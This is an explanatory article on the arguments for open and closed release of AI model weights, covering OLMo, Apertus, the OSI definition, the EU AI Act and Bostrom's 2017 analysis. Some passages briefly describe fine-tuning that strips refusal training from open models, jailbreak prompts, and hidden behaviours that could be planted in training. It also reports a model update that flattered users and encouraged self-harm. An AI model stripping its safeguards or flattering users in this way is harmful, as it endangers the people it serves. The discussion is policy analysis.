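# Open and closed release of AI models: arguments from duty and arguments from strategy

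## What can be released, and two ways of arguing about it

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it, so the companies and laboratories that train models have to decide who else gets the weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep their models closed, which means they keep the weights and let people use the model only through their own service, if at all. People have argued for more than a decade about what developers owe to others and how release affects safety, competition and power.

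### The parts of a model

An AI system has several parts, and a developer can open each to a different degree. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) lists eight, including computing hardware, data, source code, weights, the standing instructions that steer a deployed model, and the people who build it. The paper traces the view of openness as a choice between "open" and "closed" to open-source software, where openness mostly meant access to source code.

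Outsiders need different parts of a model for different purposes. The weights are enough to run it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that explaining a model's answers may also require the training data, and that replicating the model requires nearly every part. A model is fully open if its developer publishes the weights, the training code and either the training data or enough information about the data for others to rebuild the model. Most models that companies advertise as open fall well short of this, and people still dispute which of them should be called "open source".

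Developers also have knowledge that isn't included in any download, including research findings, safety methods, what their unreleased models can do and what they plan to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, uses a broader distinction between technical information and information about goals, forecasts and oversight, and recommends deciding separately whether to release each item. For instance, a developer might publish the code that defines a system's goals but withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them, so that outsiders could check the goals without gaining the capability.

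Some of this is easy for a developer to do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists several measures that a company with closed weights could adopt immediately, such as explaining its release decisions and letting outsiders visit its laboratory. A company can also publish its weights without disclosing how it tested them.

### From internal use to full release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Moving along them trades one worry against another, since tight control concentrates power and loose control makes risks harder to contain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, use a slightly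 finer scale. With restricted release added near the closed end, it runs roughly as follows. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples.)

| Release option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything |
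| Restricted release | Use the model, if the developer or a government has selected them | Choose users, watch them, cut them off |
| Hosted application | Put requests to the model in one particular app | Monitor, filter, repair or withdraw the model |
| API | Build the model into their own software | The same |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a customised version on the developer's servers | The same, and check the training examples |
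| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Publish a better version and hope that people switch |
| Fully open | Also study how the model came about, and rebuild it | The same |

The scale is untidy because it mixes who gets access with what they get. A developer could give the weights to three chosen universities, or offer a tightly filtered chat service to a billion people. Seger and colleagues (2023) therefore speak of "non-gated" downloads in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, meaning that anyone may take the weights without being vetted.

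In most of these schemes, the developer sets the level of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point about structured access, an influential proposal under which the developer offers a model's abilities only through an interface where it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. The paper proposes that regulators run the tiers instead.

### What a download allows

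A customer of a service sends inputs to a model that runs on the developer's machines, under the developer's rules, and gets outputs back. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without an internet connection, process medical records without sending them off site, or adapt the model to a language that no large company supports. Researchers also need direct access to the weights for some work on interpretability, the study of how a model computes its outputs.

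The same access lets a downloader remove the safeguards. Closed services typically combine training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and staff who close abusive accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to each once the weights are released. The filters are separate programs that a downloader can choose not to run, and there are no accounts to close. The refusal behavior is in the weights, but fine-tuning on enough examples can remove it from any model. On this view, a tamper-resistant design can at most make that removal harder.

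Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. They add that a service can put a hidden mark on everything its model generates so that others can recognise the output as artificial, but someone who downloads the model can run it without the mark.

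Two facts narrow the gap between open and closed models. First, safeguards on closed models also fail. Users get forbidden answers with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have broken safeguards through fine-tuning services that developers sell. Second, running the largest downloaded models takes serious hardware and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

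### Why nobody can take the weights back

The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every customer at once by changing the copy on its own servers. Casper and colleagues describe a case from April 2025, when OpenAI updated one of its closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

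Websites that host models can delete them. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined wrongdoer needs only one surviving copy.

Tse and colleagues call the result one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This gives an unsure developer a reason to wait, since waiting preserves both options. But waiting delays research and disadvantages users who cannot afford the closed alternative, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risk for models too weak to be dangerous. A staged release to increasingly large groups lets a developer catch some unexpected problems early, but the last stage is still irreversible.

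Keeping the weights private for now is not perfectly safe either, since someone may steal them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Arguments from duty and arguments from strategy

A normative argument about release holds that a developer owes openness, or secrecy, to someone as a duty or a right, and not only because it is useful. A strategic argument judges openness by its effects on safety, competition, power or some other goal. (Philosophers often use "normative" more broadly, for any claim about what someone ought to do. The narrower sense picks out claims that somebody is owed something.)

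It would be natural to guess that idealists want openness and strategists want secrecy. In fact both kinds of argument run in both directions.

| | For opening | For closing |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | A duty to share: scientists, users or the public have a claim on the model, or on knowledge about it | A duty not to impose irreversible risk on people who never agreed to bear it |
| Strategic | Opening to weaken a rival: a free model draws customers away from a competitor who sells one | Closing to keep a lead: rivals cannot build on what they cannot get |

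Both normative positions have supporters, sometimes in the same room. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they ran, for which 75 people from universities, companies, charities and government registered. One group's list of proposed actions included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Both are claims about what developers must do for other people, not forecasts, and they conflict whenever a compulsory release would harm those communities.

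On the strategic side, *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain by opening their models. The short-term benefits were less than half the costs at the time, so developers who open their models must be seeking longer-term gains. Weakening a rival could be one of them. CSET lists lost revenue for closed developers among the risks of open models, because some customers will use the free model instead of paying. That potential loss gives competitors of those developers a reason to release open models.

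The case for keeping models closed to preserve a lead depends on how long the lead lasts. The usual measure is the lag between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months, and Nobel and colleagues cite one of about three, so the figure depends a good deal on when and how the lag is measured. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may shorten the lag even if no weights leak. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation hold, open models are advancing at the expense of the closed developers who paid for the original work. A short lag may also add to race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to be first.

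Many arguments mix duty and strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) asks for cost-benefit analysis in place of an ideological commitment to open weights, which is a strategic argument. But it also calls it "irresponsible" to release models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, which sounds like an argument from duty. One way to tell which kind of argument an objection to release rests on is to ask whether it would still hold if release were expected to do more good than harm.

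### What would change someone's mind

A person who believes in a duty to share will not give it up because release would make the developer lose its market position. A competing moral claim is more likely to change their mind, for example that the training data came from people who never consented to its publication. So is evidence that a release fails to deliver what the developer owes. If the duty is to science, releasing the weights without the data and code fulfills it only in part, because nobody can repeat the training.

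Someone who objects to imposing irreversible risk may be just as unmoved by large benefits, especially when the benefits go to people who don't bear the risk. But evidence about the risk itself could sway them. The key quantity is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. *AI openness*, a blog post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that opening another model with a given capability may add little risk if closed services already sell that capability.

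The same post warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If every release raises the existing risk by 10%, each step looks tolerable, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level.

Decisions about release often have to be made with little evidence either way, so the dispute becomes one about the burden of proof. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, place that burden on the developer, who they argue should open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They add that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not prove safety. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* favors openness more on the same limited evidence. It argues that the added risks are in some cases speculative while the benefits are demonstrated, and that policymakers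 should weigh them accordingly.

Strategic arguments should be easier to overturn than arguments from duty, because they depend on predictions. A company that opens a model to hurt a competitor should reconsider if the competitor keeps its customers or builds the free model into its own products. It should also reconsider once it has taken the lead itself and has more to lose. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead by keeping their models closed should reconsider if rivals catch up anyway, or if the world's programmers settle on a rival's open models because no others are free. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* shares the goal of the people it criticises, which is to keep the United States ahead of China, but recommends the opposite policy because it argues that fear of open models helps China gain ground.

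### Strategy needs a goal

A strategic argument depends on its goal as well as on the facts. CSET examines open models in light of five priorities: research and innovation, national security, oversight, safety, and a balanced distribution of power in the industry. Anyone can obtain and alter an open model's weights, which is a gain to someone who fears a few dominant companies and a loss to someone who fears a hostile state. Even people who share a priority disagree. Among those who care most about safety, some want many people looking for flaws, while others worry more about users removing the safeguards. Better evidence might in principle settle this disagreement about safety. It could not settle a disagreement over priorities, because a shareholder and a defence ministry might accept all the same forecasts and still disagree about what to release.

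So strategic arguments rest on values too, though the people who make them seldom state those values. When Nobel and colleagues call openness a tool, neither good nor evil in itself, they reject the view, held by some people at the workshop, that openness is worth having for its own sake. Smith and colleagues found such a variety of values at the workshop that they conclude a legitimate value supports almost every degree of openness, so a company can call whichever degree it has chosen responsible and defend it.

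## Fully open models and the case for openness as a duty

Only a few organisations publish fully open models. Two of the best known are the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus. Ai2 is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, lead the Swiss initiative. Neither organisation has shareholders, so their claims about what science and the public should have are easier to accept as sincere than the same claims from a company that could gain by hurting a competitor.

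### What OLMo and Apertus publish, and why

In February 2024, Ai2 released its first OLMo model with the training data, the code for training and testing, the logs, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). At the time, most developers of open-weight models published little more than the weights and the code for running them. The stated purpose of *OLMo* (2024) was "to enable the scientific study of language models".

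With Olmo 3, released in late 2025, Ai2 extended this to what it calls the model flow, meaning every stage, checkpoint and piece of data that went into the model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, argue that a release should show how a model was made as well as the final result. They published the training text, about six trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the main stage, and the larger pool they drew it from. An outsider can therefore trace a chain of reasoning in the model's output back to the documents it may have come from.

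*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) also objects that many developers of open models ignore the wishes of people who own the training text, and that most of these models serve only a few languages. The team left out any web page whose owner had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to older copies of the web. They also changed the training method to make the model less able to recite its sources. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it isn't English. The team publishes the weights, checkpoints and code, with scripts that rebuild the training data from public sources.

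This is also partly strategic. *Apertus 1.5*, EPFL's 2026 announcement of a new version, describes a long-term goal of "sovereign" AI infrastructure as an alternative to commercial models. A Swiss government worried about depending on American companies could want that without believing anyone is owed a model.

### Cost and performance

Ettinger and colleagues report that training the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The figure covers running the final training recipe but leaves out salaries and most of the research that produced it.

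The Swiss team used up to 4,096 chips at once to train Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the public investment at more than 10 million chip-hours on the national supercomputer Alps, including time spent on other models. At Ai2's price per chip-hour, this would cost about $20 million, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ.

Ettinger and colleagues tested both models against Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose training data is not public. Some of the scores, in percent:

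| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion | Apertus Instruct, 70 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 30.9 | 33.6 | 30.7 |

Ai2 published everything and still came close to an open-weight model of the same size, using about a sixth of the training text. Apertus did far worse, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Its makers had not trained that version to reason at length before answering, and the tests mostly don't cover the languages they cared about. On multilingual tests, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found it the strongest of the open models they compared.

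These scores are about a year old. Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026. According to the Swiss web agency Liip, it was trained on two trillion more tokens, could accept images, and was meant to be better at following instructions, previously a clear weakness. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times and is closing the gap with rivals, but remains weak on key tasks. Some early users had called the first version "unusable".

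Meanwhile, the strongest open-weight models have become enormous. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many as Apertus and nearly ninety times as many as Olmo 3. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, but neither Ai2 nor the Swiss initiative has trained a model on that scale.

Ai2 may not try to keep pace with companies that spend billions. In March 2026 GeekWire reported that its former chief executive and several leading researchers, including a co-leader of the OLMo project, were moving to Microsoft. The chair of Ai2's board had questioned whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money, and people familiar with the matter expected Ai2's main funder to favor applied work over open foundation models. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, and a five-year, $152 million project with the National Science Foundation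 and Nvidia to build open models for science continues. The uncertainty is still awkward for anyone who thinks openness is a duty, because a duty to share what you make doesn't oblige anyone to make it, and the people most willing to share have the least money.

### Findings that belong to everyone

In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described the norms scientists hold one another to. One of them, which he called "communism" and later writers often call communality, is that scientific findings belong to the whole community, because every discovery builds on other people's work. Discoverers get credit for their findings but no right to control them, and keeping them secret breaks the norm.

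The argument from there to a duty to publish models also assumes that training a model is science, that the model is a finding, and that developers have drawn on the common stock of knowledge. The claim about developers is hard to deny. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI observes in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that nearly every major advance in the design of modern AI came out of published research, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

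The argument is weakest where it claims that a model is a finding. An astronomer should publish what the telescope showed but needn't give away the telescope, and a company could say that its model is also an instrument, or a product. On that view, the company would satisfy Merton by publishing its methods and results, even if it kept the weights. A company that never claimed to be doing science might owe even less. Merton was also describing a profession's ideals, and practice doesn't always match them. For a paper published in 1974, Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and many of them defended some secrecy.

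Thousands of researchers now study language models themselves, as a biologist studies a strain of bacteria, so the telescope comparison isn't quite right. Biologists generally expect a colleague who publishes on a new strain to share samples, because otherwise nobody else can examine it. This norm seems a better basis for a scientific duty to share models than the idea that every model is a discovery. But the duty applies most clearly to developers who publish scientific claims about their models, and a company can escape it by publishing none.

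### Claims that others can check

A separate argument, from reproducibility, doesn't depend on common ownership. Its premises are that a scientific claim deserves belief only if others can test it, and that anyone who makes such a claim owes others the means to test it.

Ettinger and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when researchers can't see a model's training data. One popular training method rewards a model for each correct answer to problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers have mostly studied this method on open-weight models without knowing what earlier training those models had. In some experiments, rewards unrelated to correctness improved scores as much as true rewards did. A possible explanation is that the earlier training data contained the test questions, so almost any further training would bring out answers the model had already learned. Someone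 who has only the weights can't check whether the data contained those questions. Ai2 therefore published a set of problems for such experiments after checking it for overlap with Olmo 3's earlier data.

When developers release only a model's weights, "that's not an open model," Landay says. "That's open distribution." Without the training data, researchers cannot study how it shaped the model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different groups. Landay wants developers to meet the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tools, and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it.

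Researchers rarely need to repeat a whole training run, which can cost millions that few can afford. They can restart training from a late checkpoint with one ingredient changed, or work with a smaller model. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models of at most 2.7 billion parameters that share one design, so that researchers can study how abilities develop as size and training increase. Ai2 also lists problems that outsiders have found by studying its open models, including gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text.

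A more serious difficulty is that only the people checking a claim need access. Medical researchers work with confidential patient records under supervision, and few people think their results unscientific. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a think tank's submission to the European Commission, cites such medical archives as a template for giving approved researchers access to the most capable models. That arrangement would be enough for reproducibility. The case for a public download also requires distrust of whoever approves the researchers. Many outside researchers have that distrust, especially when the approver is the company whose claims they want to test.

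### Users who control their tools

Richard Stallman, who started the free-software movement in the 1980s, argued that a program gives its developer power over its users unless they are free to run, study, change and share it. He reasoned on moral grounds that people increasingly conduct their lives through software, that whoever controls the software can restrict or spy on them, and that nobody should have that power over another person.

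Landay makes a similar case against closed AI services, whose customers do not own their history with the model and have no leverage to leave. They can also lose the service overnight, as happened in 2026 when a US government order forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Nextcloud, which makes office software used by Germany's federal government and others, offers an alternative. According to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*, the company chose Olmo 3 to provide AI that organisations can run on machines they manage themselves.

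Open weights mostly meet this demand, and meet it more fully than they meet the needs of science. But a user who has only the weights can't retrain the model with a particular data source excluded, or find out whether someone planted a hidden behavior during training.

Stallman's argument concerns the relationship between developers and users, but modified software can also harm other people. Altering a word processor seldom endangers strangers, whereas altering a language model may remove the training that made it refuse to help with a crime. CFG counts thousands of models on Hugging Face whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. Defenders of user freedom can answer that people may own computers and kitchen knives, and that the law punishes misuse rather than ownership. That answer holds as long as one user can do only limited damage, but it weakens as models become more capable,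 so even people who defend openness on principle have to estimate marginal risk.

### Work the public has paid for

Campaigners for open software in government use the slogan "public money, public code" to argue that taxpayers have a claim on work they funded, and shouldn't have to pay again or ask permission to use it. The argument fits Apertus well, because public institutions supplied the researchers, the money and the supercomputer. It fits OLMo only in part, because most of Ai2's support has come from Paul Allen's fortune. It has little force for a company that trained its model with private money, unless one counts the publicly funded research the company built on, and by that standard nearly every industry would owe something similar.

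Even for Apertus, the reasoning has a gap. The public can claim a benefit from what it paid for, but a free download for the whole world is only one way to provide it. Taxpayers also fund weapons research and do not expect to see it on the internet. They might prefer that the state license the model and spend the revenue on hospitals, or they might simply want the best tool. CFG favors public purchasing of European open-weight models but opposes a general requirement to buy open ones, because closed models will often work better.

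The argument does seem to establish that the decision doesn't belong to the researchers either, so a publicly funded laboratory that keeps its model closed owes the public an explanation.

### Publication as protected speech

Some people in the United States defend release on free speech grounds. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If publishing weights is like publishing code, then a law that forbids it or requires a licence for it restricts speech.

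An article in the legal publication Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models consist of modelled expression and so have a claim to be "pure speech". Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US constitutional law, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. The article grants that the point is contestable and that AI systems could still be regulated.

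Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues against the comparison with code because people write and read source code to communicate with each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a model's outputs are hard to see as communication between humans, since a chatbot can express opinions that neither its user nor its developer holds. The article allows that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional.

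Whether model weights are speech is still an open question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) suggests that, either way, a government that licenses weights should build in the protections that speech would get. In older film censorship cases, those protections included a quick decision and prompt court review.

Even if the speech argument succeeds completely, it doesn't entitle anyone to a model. A right to publish is a right against the government, and it leaves developers free not to publish. The argument can therefore defeat a ban on release, but it can't establish that Ai2 is fulfilling a duty by releasing its models or that a closed company is violating one by withholding them.

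### The duty not to impose risk

Whittlestone and Ovadya set out the other side in *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019). They start from two principles in the Montréal Declaration, a statement of AI ethics, that favor open research and caution about misuse respectively. They argue that researchers disagree about publication partly because they expect different amounts of harm and partly because they weigh the values differently. They also argue that the field needs norms for deciding when to share less.

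They use the language of responsible publication, but their argument rests on a stricter duty not to impose irreversible risk on people who never agreed to bear it. If people have a right not to be exposed to such risk, releasing a dangerous model wrongs them even if no harm results.

Taken literally, this duty forbids too much. Cars endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and chemistry textbooks endanger anyone a reader might poison. Closed models impose risks on outsiders too. A defender of the duty therefore needs either a threshold that limits it to grave and irreversible harms or an institution that can accept risks on the public's behalf. Both are mostly lacking at present. CFG points out that no common standard exists for when to release an advanced model's weights, so one company can publish what another has judged too dangerous.

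Withholding a model can also harm people, such as speakers of languages that no company serves. Those who put prudence first usually reply that failing to help people is less bad than endangering them. Many people share that intuition, but it still needs defending, because someone who goes without medical advice for a year can't recover that loss later.

### Access is not the same as control

People often say that open models democratise AI. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger and others separate four things this can mean: more people use AI, more people help build it, the profits are shared more widely, and more people influence decisions about how it is developed and used. Releasing weights clearly serves the first two. It may do little to spread the profits, since a large company with its own data centres can earn more from a free model than a small organisation can.

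Release can even work against giving people influence over decisions about AI. When a company publishes its model's weights, a few executives make an irreversible choice for everybody, however generous that choice is. A citizens' assembly or a parliament might have chosen release too, but if it had decided against it, respecting democracy would mean keeping the model closed. Seger and others conclude that openness isn't good just because it is "democratic", and that the decision should be judged by whether it reflects the interests of the people it affects.

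This weakens a popular argument for openness, but it doesn't support closed companies, whose executives also decide alone. It also bears on the duty not to impose risk, because a legitimate public decision is the most plausible way for millions of people to accept a risk without each consenting individually. Switzerland comes closer than most to such a decision. The public bodies that paid for Apertus answer to elected governments, though Swiss voters never voted on its release.

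### What counts as open source

If developers have a duty to be open, someone has to define what counts as open. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has long maintained the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what OSI calls "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

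The dispute is over the definition's data requirement, which lets developers describe data they can't legally share instead of releasing it. Critics in the free-software movement thought this conceded the main point. They argued that a description doesn't let anyone inspect what the model learned from or repeat the training, so users are only partly free to study and modify the model. They suspected OSI of lowering the standard so that enough models could pass.

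OSI answered that a requirement to publish all data would confine open-source AI to fields where publishing is legal. Hospitals can't post patient records, and in some countries the law lets developers train on copyrighted text but not redistribute it. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, took a middle position in 2024. It said that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless users had its training data on free terms, but accepted that there may be good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records. A developer who withheld data for such reasons might have done nothing wrong, even though the application would be nonfree.

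That wording seems clearest because it keeps the description of a model separate from the verdict on its maker. It also suits both cases. Ai2 publishes the training text itself, which helps science most. The Swiss team publishes scripts for rebuilding it and honors opt-outs, which respects the text's owners more, but some pages may have vanished by the time someone reruns the scripts. When OSI tested its definition on existing models, OLMo passed and Llama 2 failed, although Meta was calling its Llama models open source.

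### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The label has legal consequences in Europe. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires suppliers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements.

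For a model to qualify, its licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the supplier must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The supplier does not have to publish the training data. Qwen 3, which has a standard open-source licence, can therefore count as open source under European law even though it falls short of OSI's definition and far short of Landay's.

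Lawmakers gave their reasons for the exemption in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. They wrote that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and architecture already provides much of the transparency that the documentation rules are for. But they also acknowledged that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or copyright compliance, so they kept the copyright policy and the training summary compulsory. They accepted much of the critics' point about data, but left the definition loose and addressed the point with a separate duty. A supplier who charges for the model loses the exemption.

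The exemption also ends where a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Suppliers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against theft, whatever the licence. According to one recital, safety measures may be harder to carry out after an open release. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. The original Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is not far below the threshold. Olmo 3 needed roughly a fifth as many as Apertus.

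In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that narrowed the meaning of "open source". Licences that allow only research, forbid commercial use, or require a separate agreement once a product has too many users do not count. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, and they left the open-source exemption alone. A company that calls its licence open source when the Commission disagrees now risks a fine. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

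## Bostrom's 2017 analysis of openness as a means to an end

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom considered only the consequences of openness, and tried to work out whether more of it would make the long-term effects of AI better or worse. Someone who believes in a duty to share can often decide for release without such a forecast. Bostrom did not argue from any right to a model or its code, and he mentioned Merton's norm of shared findings only as a fact about how academics behave.

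When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and the new company OpenAI had put openness in its name. By "openness" he therefore mostly means publishing source code, algorithms and ideas promptly and for free. He says little about releasing model weights, the subject of most later disputes. He treats openness as a vector of separate quantities, each of which can be higher or lower. He notes that even the most open laboratory could go further by installing webcams so that outsiders could listen in on management meetings, so he asks what would happen if developers became somewhat more open in one respect or another.

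### Cheap access now, new ideas later

Software is a non-rival good, so one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Charging for it shuts out people who could have been given a copy at almost no cost. Giving existing software away therefore improves static efficiency, because society gets more from what it already has. Dynamic efficiency depends on whether firms keep producing new things. A firm that expects rivals to copy its ideas at once may not pay to develop any, so a temporary monopoly can do more good than harm. This trade-off goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, writing in 1942.

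Bostrom thinks that many incentives to innovate would remain without monopoly. Copying takes time, so the originator gets a head start. A mining company that invents a way to extract hard-to-reach ore profits from its own deposits even if other mines copy the technique, and a software firm can give away a program and sell support for it. Talented young researchers want to publish and build a reputation, so a laboratory that lets them can hire better people. Openness also spares innovators from negotiating over patents and duplicating one another's work. He doubts that anyone can say in general whether these gains make up for the lost profits. If openness slowed progress slightly, cheaper access might still leave people better off, but the harm from a large slowdown would outweigh that benefit.

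Bostrom concludes that one developer's choice to be more open probably speeds up progress, especially in theoretical work, while the effect of a general rule of openness is ambiguous. A general rule, such as a new law or a strong professional norm, lowers every developer's expected profit and may reduce research spending across the industry. A single laboratory that shares more than is commercially wise doesn't lower other developers' incentives in this way, and everyone still gets its results. Bostrom notes a possible exception to the single-developer case, citing a 2003 economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, philanthropic innovation drives out so much commercial innovation that growth falls.

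People arguing about release often overlook this distinction. Even if Ai2's models have helped science, a law requiring every company to publish its models might not. And if such a law would discourage investment, that is no reason for Ai2 to stop publishing its own.

Bostrom thinks faster AI progress would be good in the near term. He notes that self-driving vehicles might save many of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year. He also considers autonomous weapons, surveillance and unemployment, and judges that the benefits probably outweigh these harms. From a near-term perspective, he therefore favors almost any increase in openness.

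### The last stretch of the race

Bostrom's doubts about openness begin with AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities. Such AI raises what he calls the control problem and the political problem. The first is how to make a system do what its designers intend, and the second is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up development, making the race to build such AI closer, or drawing in more outsiders.

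Bostrom gives little weight to how openness affects the speed of AI development, because somewhat more openness would probably change the arrival date of superintelligence only modestly. An earlier date would leave less time for safety research. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so they would gain less from a general increase in openness than other AI researchers would. But an earlier superintelligence could also protect people sooner from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

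Bostrom worries more about closer competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them stay near the front. The leader then can't pause without someone overtaking it. Bostrom imagines that part of the control mechanism can be built only after the rest of the system works, and that building it takes another six months. A careful team that does this work may lose the lead to a careless one. The same applies if safety reduces performance, for example if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

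A larger group of close rivals is also more likely to include a reckless developer. If each rival independently had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, a leader with one close rival would have a 10% chance of racing against such a developer. With ten close rivals, the chance of racing against at least one would be about 65%.

### Who ends up with the power

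The same closeness makes it harder for one company or clique to keep the benefits of AI for itself, which Bostrom counts in favor of openness. Preventing this was part of OpenAI's original purpose. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

But openness also makes a singleton less likely. Bostrom uses this term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to solve problems of global coordination. A singleton could be a dictatorship or an arrangement in which many people have a say. Bostrom worries about a world without one because some future technology may make attack far easier than defence. If anyone with a modest laboratory could engineer a devastating organism, each additional independent power with the means would make its release more likely. He judges the political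 effects of openness to be negative overall when the aim is to minimise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.

This is one of the more disputable steps in the argument. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely a singleton is to be benign, and a permanent world tyranny would also be a kind of ruin. Someone who thinks a singleton is more likely to be tyrannical could accept everything else he says and still count the political effects in favor of openness.

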